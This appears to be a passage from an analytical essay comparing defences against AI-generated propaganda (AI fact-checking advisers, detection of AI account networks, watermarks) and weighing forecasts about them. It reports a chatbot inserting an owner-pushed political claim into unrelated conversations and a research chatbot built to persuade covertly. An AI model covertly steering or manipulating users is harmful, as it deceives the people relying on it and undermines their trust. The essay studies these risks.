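| Defence | Closest precedent | Drift and adaptation | Disputed labels | Incentives |
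|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisers | Automatic truth labelling, which missed | Moderate: search helps with new events, but opponents plant false sources | Strong: contested claims, and true statements that mislead | Depends on who runs the adviser |
| Finding AI account networks | Removal of fake accounts, which partly worked | Strong for text and timing, weaker for phone numbers and devices | Weak for secret control, stronger where honest users write with AI | Moderate: wrongful bans cost users, and fake activity can look like growth |
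| Watermarks and provenance | File matching, which lasted | Weak where tools add marks, strong where they don't or where people strip them | Weak: a mark either is there or isn't | Strong: platforms leave out labels they could show |

Forecasts for automatic truth labelling repeatedly missed, but spam filters, file matching and the removal of fake accounts worked well enough to keep. Some forecasts were also too vague to be proved wrong. So the record is a much stronger reason to doubt AI advisers that judge truth than to doubt watermarks.

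The claim about the present holds up better, because at least one of the old causes strongly affects every defence. The cause differs between defences, though, so it makes little sense to discount all three forecasts equally. Google's software can probably recognise a SynthID mark about as reliably as Google says, so that forecast needs hardly any discount. LinkedIn's hope that "everyone" will be able to identify AI images needs a large one, because it depends on other companies' tools, the platforms and the viewers. It is doubtful whether people will consult AI advisers, and whether the advisers will treat disputed claims fairly.

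Discounting a forecast also doesn't mean predicting failure. If someone is 90% sure that a defence will work and similar claims have come true about half the time, it would be reasonable to move some way towards 50%, and further if nobody has tested the defence outside a laboratory, but not to 10%.

### Equal models, private tools and successful notes

Defenders now have models as good as the attackers'. This is an important change, since in 2017 no machine could read a claim and look for evidence, and now anyone can use one. But equal models don't make checking as cheap as writing. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) had seven leading LLMs write misleading articles on 60 real-world topics and had AI agents check them. Depending on the model and method, checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. Some articles cited real agencies for claims that the agents couldn't settle without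 experts or private data.

But a defender doesn't have to check everything. If a propagandist spends $100 on articles that cost 169 times as much to check, checking them all would cost $16,900. If only one in a hundred finds an audience, the defender can wait and check just those, for $169. Some people will have read the articles before the checks arrive, as also happens when a detector is updated late. When both sides have equally good models, defenders are better off than they were in 2017, but they still act after the propagandist does.

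Another objection is that people can run their own tools. If a user's own assistant checks what they read, it no longer matters whether a platform like Meta wants to remove a scam or label it. The old threshold for removal also matters much less when the tool only advises.

Someone who relies on an AI assistant for protection from manipulation also depends on whoever runs it. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including some about baseball. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how an owner could steer a chatbot. This case was easy to spot, but they argue that outsiders could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. Such audits are cheap and don't need the company's cooperation, though personalised answers would make them harder.

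People also have to use the assistant for this purpose, and they seldom do. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. Their covert chatbot persuaded few people because political conversations were so rare, and an honest chatbot would correct few people for the same reason. An assistant that checked everything a user read without being asked would avoid this problem, but the access it needed would give a dishonest owner far more power to manipulate users than an ordinary chatbot does.

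The success of AI-written notes on X is the best objection to any claim that new defences must fail as earlier ones did. But notes need approval from people in opposing camps, and the software that writes them stays silent on nearly all posts. The new defences mostly lack both advantages. An AI adviser could adopt some of this, for example by having raters with different politics score a sample of its answers. Notes can't do much about manipulation in private conversations, which nobody else sees. They also work best when there is a claim to correct, and the heat pump advice contains none.

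Forecasts of disaster deserve the same skepticism. AI can beat elite debaters, but to decide elections it would have to reach enough voters, hold their attention, and persuade them close enough to polling day for the effect to last. The one long field test found a shift of about 1 point on a subject that its designers had picked because opinions on it were easy to move. Velez and colleagues note that even a shift of that size could matter in a close election. Their test covered a single chatbot that followed restrained instructions, so it can't rule out larger effects from a model a company had trained to persuade, or from thousands of AI accounts that start conversations themselves.
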